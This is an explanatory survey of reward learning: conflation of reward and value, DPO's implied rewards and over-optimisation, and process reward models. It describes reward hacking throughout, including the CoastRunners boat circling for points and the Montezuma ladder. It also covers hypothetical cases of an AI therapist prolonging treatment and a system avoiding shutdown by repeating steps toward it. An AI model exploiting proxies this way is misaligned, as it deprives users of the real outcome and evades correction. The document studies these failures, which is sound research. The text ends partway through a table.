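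Changing the question to ask which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised the standard formula's accuracy from 54.8 to 65.2 per cent. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" left the regret formula's accuracy almost unchanged, perhaps because people were already choosing on that basis. The question designers ask therefore partly determines whether a program learns something closer to reward or to advantage.

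## When value is paid out as reward

If people judge behaviour by where it leads, a program designed to treat their judgements as measures of reward alone may learn that a state is rewarding when it only leads to reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, analyses how much damage this error can do.

The paper's opening example is Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching her choices. She picks vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream. If the assistant treats eating vegetables as her goal when it is only a means to health, it will keep serving her food she doesn't enjoy.

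### Degrees of conflation

The researchers call this error *conflation* of reward and value. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling, it is a weighted average of the true reward and the value of the state:

c · r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) · r(s) + β · V(s)

The same c, k and β must work in every state, and c must be positive. β, the *degree of conflation*, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 0.1 the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value, and at β = 1 it is value alone.

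The definition allows for c and k because the tasks never end, and in such tasks, multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the best policy. Total reward can also grow without limit, so the researchers judge a policy by its average reward per step. V(s) then measures how far the best policy, starting from s, gets ahead of or falls behind its long-run average.

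### A goal that is slow to come round again

The central example has three states. An agent receives 0 for each step in the *common state*, −1 at the *instrumental goal* and a large reward M at the *terminal goal*. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, it can choose to stay or move. An attempt to move from the common state to the instrumental goal succeeds only with a small probability ε. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state.

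Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always tries to move spends 15 steps on average in the common state, then one step at each goal. It earns 19 in 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

The values are measured relative to the common state, which is set at 0. An agent earns nothing there, so it falls 1.12 behind the average with each step. Getting out takes 15 steps on average, so an agent already at the instrumental goal is 15 × 1.12, or about 16.8, better off. The terminal goal is worth about 18.9, because the agent earns 20 there, 18.9 more than the average, and then returns to the common state.

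If designers use these values as the reward, waiting at the instrumental goal earns 16.8 at every step. Moving on earns 18.9 once, followed by a long stretch in the common state with no reward, so a full round earns about 35.6 over 17 steps, or 2.1 per step. The agent therefore waits, and its true reward is −1 per step.

The values themselves are correct. An agent that chose greedily between them would go from the instrumental goal, worth 16.8, to the terminal goal, worth 18.9, and behave perfectly. The harm comes from adding the values up over time, which lets the agent collect the same expected future reward again at every step. Exact advantages prevent this because waiting has an advantage of −2.1. The potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues also prevents it.

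### How slight the error can be

Full conflation is an extreme case. With the same M and ε, smaller degrees give these results:

| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward per step for waiting | Proxy reward per step for always moving | True reward per step after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.76 | 2.10 | −1 |

The error does no harm when β is below about 0.13, but above that the agent performs as badly as possible.

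The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that maximises the proxy in the three-state problem earns a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

These conditions become demanding when the conflation is slight. The proof in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a conflation of 1 per cent, that means a chance of leaving below 1 in 300 and a terminal reward above 90,000. Harm can occur under much weaker conditions, but the algebra of the example shows that it requires ε below β and M above 1/β. At 1 per cent, the agent must therefore typically spend more than 100 steps in the common state between visits to the goals, and reaching the terminal goal must be worth more than 100 times what the agent loses by waiting one step.

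The geometry that Skalse and colleagues used for reward hacking helps explain the sensitivity. If we plot each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, the available policies fill a triangle. One corner is the policy of staying in the common state, another is waiting at the instrumental goal, and the top corner is always moving. Even the best policy spends only 1 step in 17 at the terminal goal, so the triangle is very flat. The true reward points almost straight up and selects the top corner. Mixing in some value tilts the reward to one side, and the flatter the triangle, the less tilt it takes to select the corner where the agent waits.

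### How comparisons turn value into reward

Designers might mix value into a reward by hand, but it can also get in through people's choices. The paper's other two theorems use the choice formula of Marklund and Van Roy, which scores a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, the rewards along the way plus the person's estimate of the last state's value:

B = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T−1) + V(s_T)

The probability of a choice is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. In chess, for example, a person who only wants to win may prefer a segment that ends with the opponent's queen captured, because they expect the capture to lead to a win.

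The second theorem applies when people choose in this way and know the correct values, but the program assumes that they only add up reward. People compare single steps that start from the same state, and together the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the program learns a reward equal to V plus a constant, which is complete conflation. This happens because both steps in a comparison start with the same reward, which cancels, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The standard formula has no term for value, so the program records the difference as reward.

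In the three-state example, a person comparing "stay" with "move" at the instrumental goal would choose "move" 89 per cent of the time. The program learns from such choices that the terminal goal scores 2.1 more than the instrumental goal. It learns from comparisons of successful and failed moves out of the common state that the instrumental goal scores 16.8 more than the common state. An agent trained to maximise its total score then waits at the instrumental goal, even though people usually prefer moving on.

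According to the third theorem, an agent trained on this learned reward earns −1 per step whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With a 1-in-15 chance of leaving, that threshold is about 1.08. The agent loses 1 in reward on the way to the terminal goal, so going there is worthwhile only if M is above 1. Learning from comparisons of single steps therefore fails in nearly every version of this task where the goal is worth reaching.

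No real data set would be large enough to establish the 16.8 figure, since a person following the formula would prefer the failed move only about once in 19 million comparisons. But the program can go wrong without learning it exactly. If it has learned the gap of 2.1 between the two goals, it does better by waiting as soon as it rates the instrumental goal more than about 0.14 above the common state. With longer segments, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. The researchers say that severe misalignment also results in that case, but their theorem covers only single steps.

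### Progress that an agent can repeat

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect the same failure in other environments that have two properties:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but their true reward is well below average.

They have proved this only for their three-state example. Two older cases with hand-written rewards do fit the description, though.

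In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for getting closer to its goal. So the agent circled the goal at varying distances, collecting more reward each time it approached.

The other is a boat race in the video game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes. Players are meant to finish the course quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep scoring without finishing the race, by circling and timing each lap to hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

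OpenAI's researchers used the game's own score, assuming it reflected the aim of finishing the race. They hadn't designed the points as a progress reward, but DeepMind (2020) treats them as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. Neither the bicycle nor the boat learned its reward from people, so these cases show what repeatable progress rewards can do, but give no evidence about whether human comparisons produce such rewards.

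### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used learned rewards to train agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent began by imitating an expert. The researchers then fitted a reward model to up to 6,800 choices between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and trained the agent to maximise the model's output.

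Normally the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. In a separate test, the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent's reward from the frozen model rose sharply while its real score collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. A video from the study shows the agent staying on the top rung instead of going on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* presents this as a conflation of means and ends. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs, and the agent can be on the top rung any number of times, but completing the level ends the game.

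The ladder is weaker evidence about human foresight than it first appears, because in most of the experiments a program made the choices by comparing the true game scores of the two clips. The frozen reward models seem to come from those experiments, since the researchers took the best of several runs and had only one run with human labels to examine. The program used only the points within each clip, so its choices can't reflect an expectation that the ladder leads to a key. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to timing. A comparison shows which clip contained more points but not which moment earned them, so the model can assign reward to the wrong moment. If it gives the ladder some of the reward that belongs to the key, the result looks like conflation but has a different cause.

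The runs with human labels provide clearer examples. The annotators were contractors instructed to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout they nevertheless cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Annotators also tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and useless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Mistaken labels also contributed to the poor result in that game.

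Human foresight wasn't always harmful. In Beamrider, human labels led to better play than the program's labels, probably because the annotators rewarded useful progress. In most games, the two kinds of labels worked about equally well.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continued labelling, annotators could mark an exploit as bad once it became common, and the next version of the reward model would stop rewarding it. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) also recommends that systems keep learning about reward as they act, especially before risky decisions. This protection takes continuing human effort and works only for exploits that people can recognise from what they see.

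### A therapist and an off switch

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also describe two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often expose a patient to a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as hand washing, and ask them to resist it, at first perhaps for a minute and later for longer. A reward model fitted to comparisons of therapy transcripts would probably reward these short periods of restraint, since they are steps towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, and the reward stops too. A system that maximised its total reward might therefore repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Its developers would presumably notice and correct this, but the system might then pursue another subgoal that also needed correcting.

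The example depends on training the system to maximise reward over the whole course of treatment, not one reply at a time.

The other case is a system that avoids being switched off even though the person's goal is for it to switch itself off. Given that goal, steps towards shutdown have a high value. If the learned reward is high for those steps, the system may get the most reward by repeating them without ever completing the shutdown. The researchers offer this as a possible mechanism and did not test it. It differs from the usual explanation, which is that a system avoids shutdown because staying on is useful for many goals.

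### How often does it matter?

The three-state example shows that rewarding people's subgoals doesn't always encourage a system to do a task the way people would. But it doesn't show that progress rewards usually fail, and there is a good deal of evidence that they help. The learned rewards of Ibarz and colleagues led to better play than imitation in seven of the nine games. In the small grid tasks of Knox and colleagues, mistaking advantage for reward was usually harmless. OpenAI notes that imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well. Evolution may have produced something similar, since biologists often explain the desires for food and play as built-in rewards for things that only indirectly help an animal to reproduce.

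These successes are compatible with the theory, which predicts harm only where an agent can gain more by repeating a step than by finishing the task. Designers can look for such steps in advance. Two warning signs are that reward stops once the agent succeeds and that the agent can easily return to a halfway point.

The researchers acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real systems. It requires the same mixture of reward and value in every state, whereas a real reward model may overrate some means and not others. The failure doesn't depend on this uniformity. With M at 20 and a 1-in-15 chance of leaving, the agent waits if the proxy gives the instrumental goal more than 1.25 per step, even if the proxy is correct everywhere else. The researchers leave a looser definition and a more general theorem to future work.

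The paper also doesn't show how the failure appears in practice. It doesn't measure any current reward model, so it gives no estimate of β for a system in use. Measuring β would be difficult because it requires knowing separately what people want for its own sake and what they expect to follow from each state.

### Learning reward and value side by side

Marklund and Van Roy proved that their remedy, learning r and V together from a person's choices, recovers what the person wants under two assumptions. The person's long-run preferences must fit some reward function, and the person must prefer one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. If r and V together account for all such preferences, then r ranks long-run outcomes as the person does, even if the imagined future is unrealistic. If people judge segments by total reward alone, the formula still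 works, with V equal to zero everywhere.

This approach needs more data. When the researchers multiplied the simulated person's values in their 25-square grid by 2, 4 or 8, learning slowed significantly, because value then influenced each choice more and reward influenced it less. The three-state problem looks hard for the same reason, since the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and a reward of only −1.

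Designers can reduce the problem by comparing segments that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Suppose one segment waits one step at the instrumental goal and then moves to the terminal goal, while the other starts in the common state and moves to the instrumental goal, then the terminal goal. The rewards before the final state add up to −2 and −1 respectively, so the formula predicts that people choose the segment without the wait 73 per cent of the time. These choices show that a step at the instrumental goal is worse than a step in the common state, and they would be interpreted correctly even under the standard formula. Such pairs sped up learning in the grid, especially when the values were large. They are harder to find in a complex environment, where two segments rarely end in exactly the same state.

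## A preference-tuned language model as an action-value function

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy needs a model of reward and a model of value. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to tune language models, trains neither. It adjusts the language model directly so that its probabilities fit people's choices between pairs of answers. The tuned model still implies a reward for every answer, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate.

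### From a reward to a loss

The usual method fits a separate reward model r first and trains the language model against it second. For a prompt x and an answer y, this second stage maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the original model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from π_ref by averaging log(π/π_ref) over answers generated by π. A large β keeps π close to π_ref.

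Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages into one:

1. The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
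3. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels.

Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, so the method is practical only because of this cancellation. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ( β log(π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)) )

where σ is the logistic curve. Training lowers this loss directly, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

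The implied reward of an answer is β log(π/π_ref). If β is 0.1 and tuning doubles an answer's probability, its implied reward is 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07. If tuning also halves the rejected answer's probability, the gap between the two implied rewards is 0.14, and the formula predicts that people pick the chosen answer 53 per cent of the time. For a prediction of 73 per cent, the gap must be 1, so tuning must raise the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of about 22,000. If each answer has 100 words, tuning can do this by making every word of the chosen answer 5 per cent more likely and every word of the rejected one 5 per cent less likely.

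Rafailov and colleagues proved that this shortcut doesn't restrict which preferences a model can learn. They tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for those of a model trained by reinforcement learning. They left open how over-optimising a reward would show up in DPO, and wondered whether a slight decline in performance late in one of their runs was an example.

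### Each token as an action

This derivation treats a whole answer as one action, but a language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) repeated the derivation with each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token to it.

A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the same relation between Q and policy that IQ-Learn uses. The scores are therefore action values for some reward function. For a model tuned to the best policy, the reward r satisfies

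β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the advantage, which is the reward after potential-based shaping with V as the potential. Here V includes the penalty for diverging from the original model. So the implied reward of a single token measures how much that token raised or lowered the answer's expected value.

Suppose the original model gets the salary in a summary right half the time, and the rest of the summary is the same either way. The finished summary receives a reward of 0.1 if the figure is right and 0 if it is wrong. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes the right figure 73 per cent of the time. The implied reward is then about 0.04 for the right figure, −0.06 for the wrong one and 0 for every other token, even though the actual reward comes only at the end of the summary.

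The derivation has several conditions:

- Adding a token must have a certain result. If a user's reply or the output of a tool arrives halfway through, chance affects the next state and the values no longer cancel exactly.
- The text must never return to an earlier state, which holds because it only grows.
- Both answers must start from the same prompt and run to the end, where V is zero.
- People must choose by total reward. The regret model makes the same predictions here, because a finished answer's total advantage is its total reward minus the V of the prompt, which both answers share.

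Even under these conditions, the tuned model determines only the advantages, not the level of Q, as with the expert in IQ-Learn. The accuracy of the learned advantages depends on the training data.

### Credit and search

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using only a handful of examples. In one, they took a correct summary of a post about a $38,000 job offer, changed the salary to $250,000 and changed "entry level position" to "management position". The implied rewards hardly changed except at the two errors, although people had only ever compared whole summaries.

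Later measurements are less encouraging. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, cite work in which the implied reward overweighted punctuation and line breaks. In their own tests, the tokens with the largest implied rewards early in training overlapped by only 56 per cent with those late in training. They suggest that the noise occurs mostly early in training, so a developer who uses a tuned model to assign credit to tokens should at least know when its training stopped.

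The same equation simplifies search. A search program normally adds up the rewards along a partial text and needs a separate model to estimate the value of what remains. If the tuned model is exact, the values cancel, and the total, including the penalty for diverging from the original model, equals β times the text's log-probability under the tuned model plus a constant. The program then only needs to find the most probable text.

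Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 10 to 15 per cent more often when the search kept five texts instead of one. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse. A wider search could do no harm if the action values were exact, so the decline suggests the search was finding texts the model overrated. A model trained by reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, but its summaries got worse when the search kept more than two texts.

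### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some hoped that DPO would avoid reward hacking, since it does not train a separate system against a fixed and imperfect reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* still made a similar argument in 2025, saying that the implied reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training. This is true by construction, but it means any error in the implied reward is also an error in the policy.

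Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three widen the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed margin, and IPO also penalises gaps that are too wide. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set.

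As the models moved away from the original model, quality first rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data and then got worse. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately. IPO was the most robust, with little or no decline at the largest size.

The curve resembles one that earlier researchers found for separate reward models, in which quality follows d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the match is weak evidence of a shared cause. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. A developer also couldn't identify the best model from the training statistics, because how accurately the implied reward ranked pairs hardly predicted the quality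 of the summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is that DPO's loss constrains only the answers in the data, a tiny fraction of those the model could write. The usual explanation is that, in reinforcement learning, the language model tries out new answers and finds some that the reward model scores too highly. This doesn't apply to DPO, which never tries out answers during training.

In the smallest example, a prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. If the first two were equally likely before training, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. It is therefore just as low for a model that gives nearly all the probability to the third answer and splits the rest equally as for one that gives the first two 50 per cent each. In a slightly larger test, a small network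 learned from a single comparison between two paths through a tree of choices. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the comparison.

Rafailov and colleagues note that reward hacking isn't well defined for methods like DPO, because they have no separate proxy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats the reward implied by a DPO-tuned model as the proxy, since the model is the best policy for that reward. On that reading, DPO still has a proxy, even though it removes the second training process.

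### When good answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implied rewards, so training can make both answers less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. *From r to Q* explains why this often happens. Developers usually begin by training the original model on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble what it already writes. The implied reward, averaged over the original model's own output, starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the tuned model differs from the original. In the salary example, the average of 0.04 and −0.06 is −0.01.

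Several developers add a term to the loss that keeps the preferred answers likely. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined whether keeping this likelihood high is worthwhile. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, then compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of leading chatbots.

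The best models gave the preferred answers a middling likelihood. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, while somewhat lower likelihood went with more varied answers and a higher win rate. When the likelihood fell too far, the models began to choose irrelevant or nonsensical tokens. A reward model judged the answers, so the win rates only approximate human judgments.

Shi and colleagues found two warning signs. With DPO and IPO, probability first spreads more evenly across the ten most likely next tokens and then less evenly, and this reversal often coincides with the peak in quality. With the hinge loss, the total probability of the ten most likely tokens falls, so the model picks unlikely ones more often and may drift into another language. They suggest monitoring both the evenness and the total probability, and stopping training when either falls.

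### Diagnoses and remedies since 2025

A model's implied reward also depends heavily on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implied and separate reward models on the same short answers, which either agreed or disagreed with a statement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate models were still always right, while the implied rewards did far worse than guessing and were right only about 2 per cent of the time.

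Their analysis attributes this to the implied reward's dependence on specific tokens. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implied reward can rise only if particular tokens become more likely, which can make the tokens of a paraphrase less likely. In tests on ordinary chat data, implied rewards did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated answers, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

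Other work attributes the problem to the loss. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if someone labels a pair the wrong way round, DPO can raise the worse answer's implied reward without limit. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO and similar methods can strike a poor balance between people's preferences and the original model. They propose a loss that specifies this balance directly and has no implied reward.

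Some remedies keep DPO and constrain it further. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) links DPO's overlong, repetitive answers to redundancy that develops inside the network, and limits changes to the network's parameters as well as its output. Zhao and colleagues instead give each token's implied reward a weight that depends on the reward's size and on how uncertain the original model was at that point. A small extra network updates these weights throughout training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate compared with DPO from 40.8 to 50.6 per cent on one benchmark and from 36.2 to 43.3 per cent on another. On a third, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9, which they leave to future work to explain. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards others, which would fit the failure of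 the length correction in 2024.

Better data may help more directly, because the problem arises from answers the data don't cover. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes repeated rounds of DPO, with improved answers in each. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness stayed largely stable, with no consistent sign of reward hacking. Without the improved answers, the model won fewer comparisons on unfamiliar prompts. The stable scores rule out a broad loss of ability, but the model could still have learned narrower exploits.

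Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that raising β, which looks like an even simpler safeguard, can backfire if developers later continue training with reinforcement learning. They tuned a model by DPO with β at 0.31, 1 and 2.38, trained each version further against a learned reward, and tracked its real accuracy on school mathematics. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. But three values of β are weak evidence for a trend, and for most of the training the measured gap between learned and real reward was negative, the opposite of what hacking should produce. They attribute the result to a large β making a model's output less varied, yet the three versions were almost equally varied after DPO. The strength of the penalty in the later training also depended on β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious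 tuning from the effect of the later training.

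## Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

DPO compares whole answers, so it assigns credit to each token only as a by-product. Developers who train a language model to work through long problems often score the reasoning directly instead. They use a *process reward model*, which takes a question and a partly written solution and scores the latest step.

An *outcome reward*, by contrast, depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are easy to obtain where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but don't show which step caused a success or a failure. If a 30-step solution goes wrong at step 12, an outcome reward penalizes the 11 good steps before it as much as the mistake itself. Step scores can avoid this, but they come from a learned model, which *VeriGate* (2026) warns can be biased and open to reward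 hacking, whereas a trustworthy answer checker is hard to exploit.

### What a step score estimates

Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a word problem before it starts writing. It sets up the right equation, restates the question and then makes an arithmetic slip. A process reward model might estimate any of the quantities in this table:

| Step | Is it correct? | Chance of a right answer from here | Change in that chance |
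|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | Yes | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.8 | 0 |
| Makes a slip | No | 0.1 | −0.7 |

People label correctness by reading solutions and marking each step right or wrong. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how Lightman and colleagues used such labels to train a model that judges candidate solutions. This improved performance by about 8 per cent compared with training the model on final answers. Training on final answers also teaches the model to approve flawed reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. But marking every step takes a lot of human labour.

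If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value V of the text so far is the chance that the final answer will be right. A program can estimate V without human labels by having a model finish the solution many times from the same point. If 8 of 10 attempts end in the right answer, the label is 0.8. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *rePIRL* that this takes a lot of computation. They also point out that the labels reflect only the final result, so they can't reward a step for being concise.

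The change in that chance is an advantage. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) adds it to the usual outcome-based signal, so that step a after text s earns

Q(s, a) + α · A_μ(s, a)

Here Q is the chance that the model in training succeeds after the step. A_μ is how much the step changes the chance that a second model μ, called the prover, succeeds, and α is the weight on A_μ. A step that only restates the question gets no reward from A_μ, because a capable prover is equally likely to succeed before and after it.

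The prover has to differ from the model being trained. If they were the same, the second term would be α(Q − V). V is the same for every next step, so the extra term would rank the steps exactly as Q does. A prover that is too strong doesn't help either. It can recover from almost any mistake, so nearly every step has an advantage close to zero.

The choice of quantity matters most when a program adds up the scores. If the model earns 1 for each correct step, it can earn another point every time it restates the question. If it earns the chance of success at each step, every restatement adds 0.8, which again treats a value as a reward. If it earns the change in that chance, the total is always the final chance minus the initial one, here 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, however often the model repeats itself. This last method is potential-based shaping with V as the potential.

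### Step scores from expert solutions

Human marks and repeated completions are both expensive, while worked solutions by experts are often easy to find. Inverse reinforcement learning can look for a reward that favours those solutions. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called R-AIRL. Like GAIL, it trains two networks against each other:

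1. The language model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. The program sorts solutions into a good set and a bad set. The good set contains the expert's solutions and any of the model's own that reach the same final answer. The bad set contains the model's other solutions, together with copies of expert solutions into which the program has inserted errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.
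3. A second network, the critic, estimates at each token the probability D that the solution belongs to the good set.
4. Each token gets the reward log D − log(1 − D). This is 2.2 if D is 0.9, zero if D is 0.5 and −2.2 if D is 0.1.
5. The program averages these rewards over each solution. It then makes every token more likely in solutions that beat the average for their question, and less likely in the others.

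The critic and the language model take turns to train, with three updates of the critic for each update of the language model.

In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, treating all expert solutions as good and all the model's as bad gave 31 per cent accuracy. Sorting solutions by final answer raised this to 56 per cent. Without sorting, the critic can do well by recognising the expert's style. But wherever the expert is right, comparing the model's final answer with the expert's amounts to checking whether it is correct, so the method gets much of its information from outcomes.

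Fanconi and colleagues trained the critic in three ways: on every token, on every fifteenth token and on the last token only. They compared the results with plain imitation of the expert solutions, and with training on an outcome reward from an answer checker. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved at the first attempt:

| Model | Imitation | Critic, last token | Critic, every 15 tokens | Critic, every token | Answer checker |
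|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

They also tested the three models on medical exam questions and on MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard questions from many subjects. R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, counting only the best version of the critic for each combination. The answer checker beat both in all nine.

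The method is meant to score steps, but the version with the least detailed scores usually did best. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the detailed version's failures to noise in the reward, which arises when the critic scores tokens wrongly. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not.

The problem may come partly from what the critic estimates. Every token in a solution has the same label, so the best prediction at any point is the probability that a solution beginning this way belongs to the good set. This probability is close to a value, but step 5 averages it as if it were a reward. A solution whose first 90 tokens score 2.2 each and whose wrong ending of 10 tokens scores −2.2 each still averages about 1.8. A critic that scores only the last token evaluates the finished solution, so a promising start doesn't raise the score by itself. Step 5 also treats all the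 tokens in a solution alike, so even the detailed version doesn't show which step the language model should change.

The detailed scores were more useful for finding mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one wrong number or operator into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the critic's reward. The drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. The test favoured the critic, which had trained on errors of the same kind.

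The critic was also useful for choosing among finished solutions. Picking whichever of 16 solutions had the highest average score raised accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest improvement, from 38.4 to 55.7 per cent, was for the Qwen model that had collapsed when trained on the every-token scores. Choosing among 16 solutions is much less likely to exploit the critic's errors than thousands of training updates are, so scores too inaccurate for training can still be good enough for choosing a solution.

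### Adding step scores to an answer check

Wu and colleagues use a more classical form of IRL. They assume that an expert writes a solution τ with probability exp(r(τ))/z, where r(τ) is the total reward of its tokens. The number z adds up exp(r) over every possible text, which no computer can do. But a program can estimate z from solutions that the current language model writes, by averaging

w = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ)

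where π(τ) is the probability that the model writes τ. Suppose only two texts were possible, with exp(r) equal to 3 and 1, so that z is 4. If the model writes each half the time, the ratios are 6 and 2, which average 4. If it writes them 75 and 25 per cent of the time, both ratios are exactly 4. The estimate therefore becomes more reliable as the model approaches the best policy for the current reward.

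One round of training goes as follows:

1. The language model writes four solutions to each problem, and a checker marks their final answers.
2. The program adds the correct solutions to the expert ones and keeps only the wrong ones as examples of the model's own behaviour.
3. It adjusts the process reward model to raise the average token score of the expert group and lower that of the wrong solutions, with more weight on those that have a high w. It uses averages instead of totals to discourage reward hacking.
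4. It trains the language model on the outcome reward plus the step scores multiplied by 0.05 or 0.1, comparing each solution with the others for the same problem.

The expert solutions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 coding problems. Wu and colleagues then tested two small models on five sets of mathematics problems and two of coding problems. These are the average percentages solved:

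| Training | 3B, maths | 3B, coding | 4B, maths | 4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
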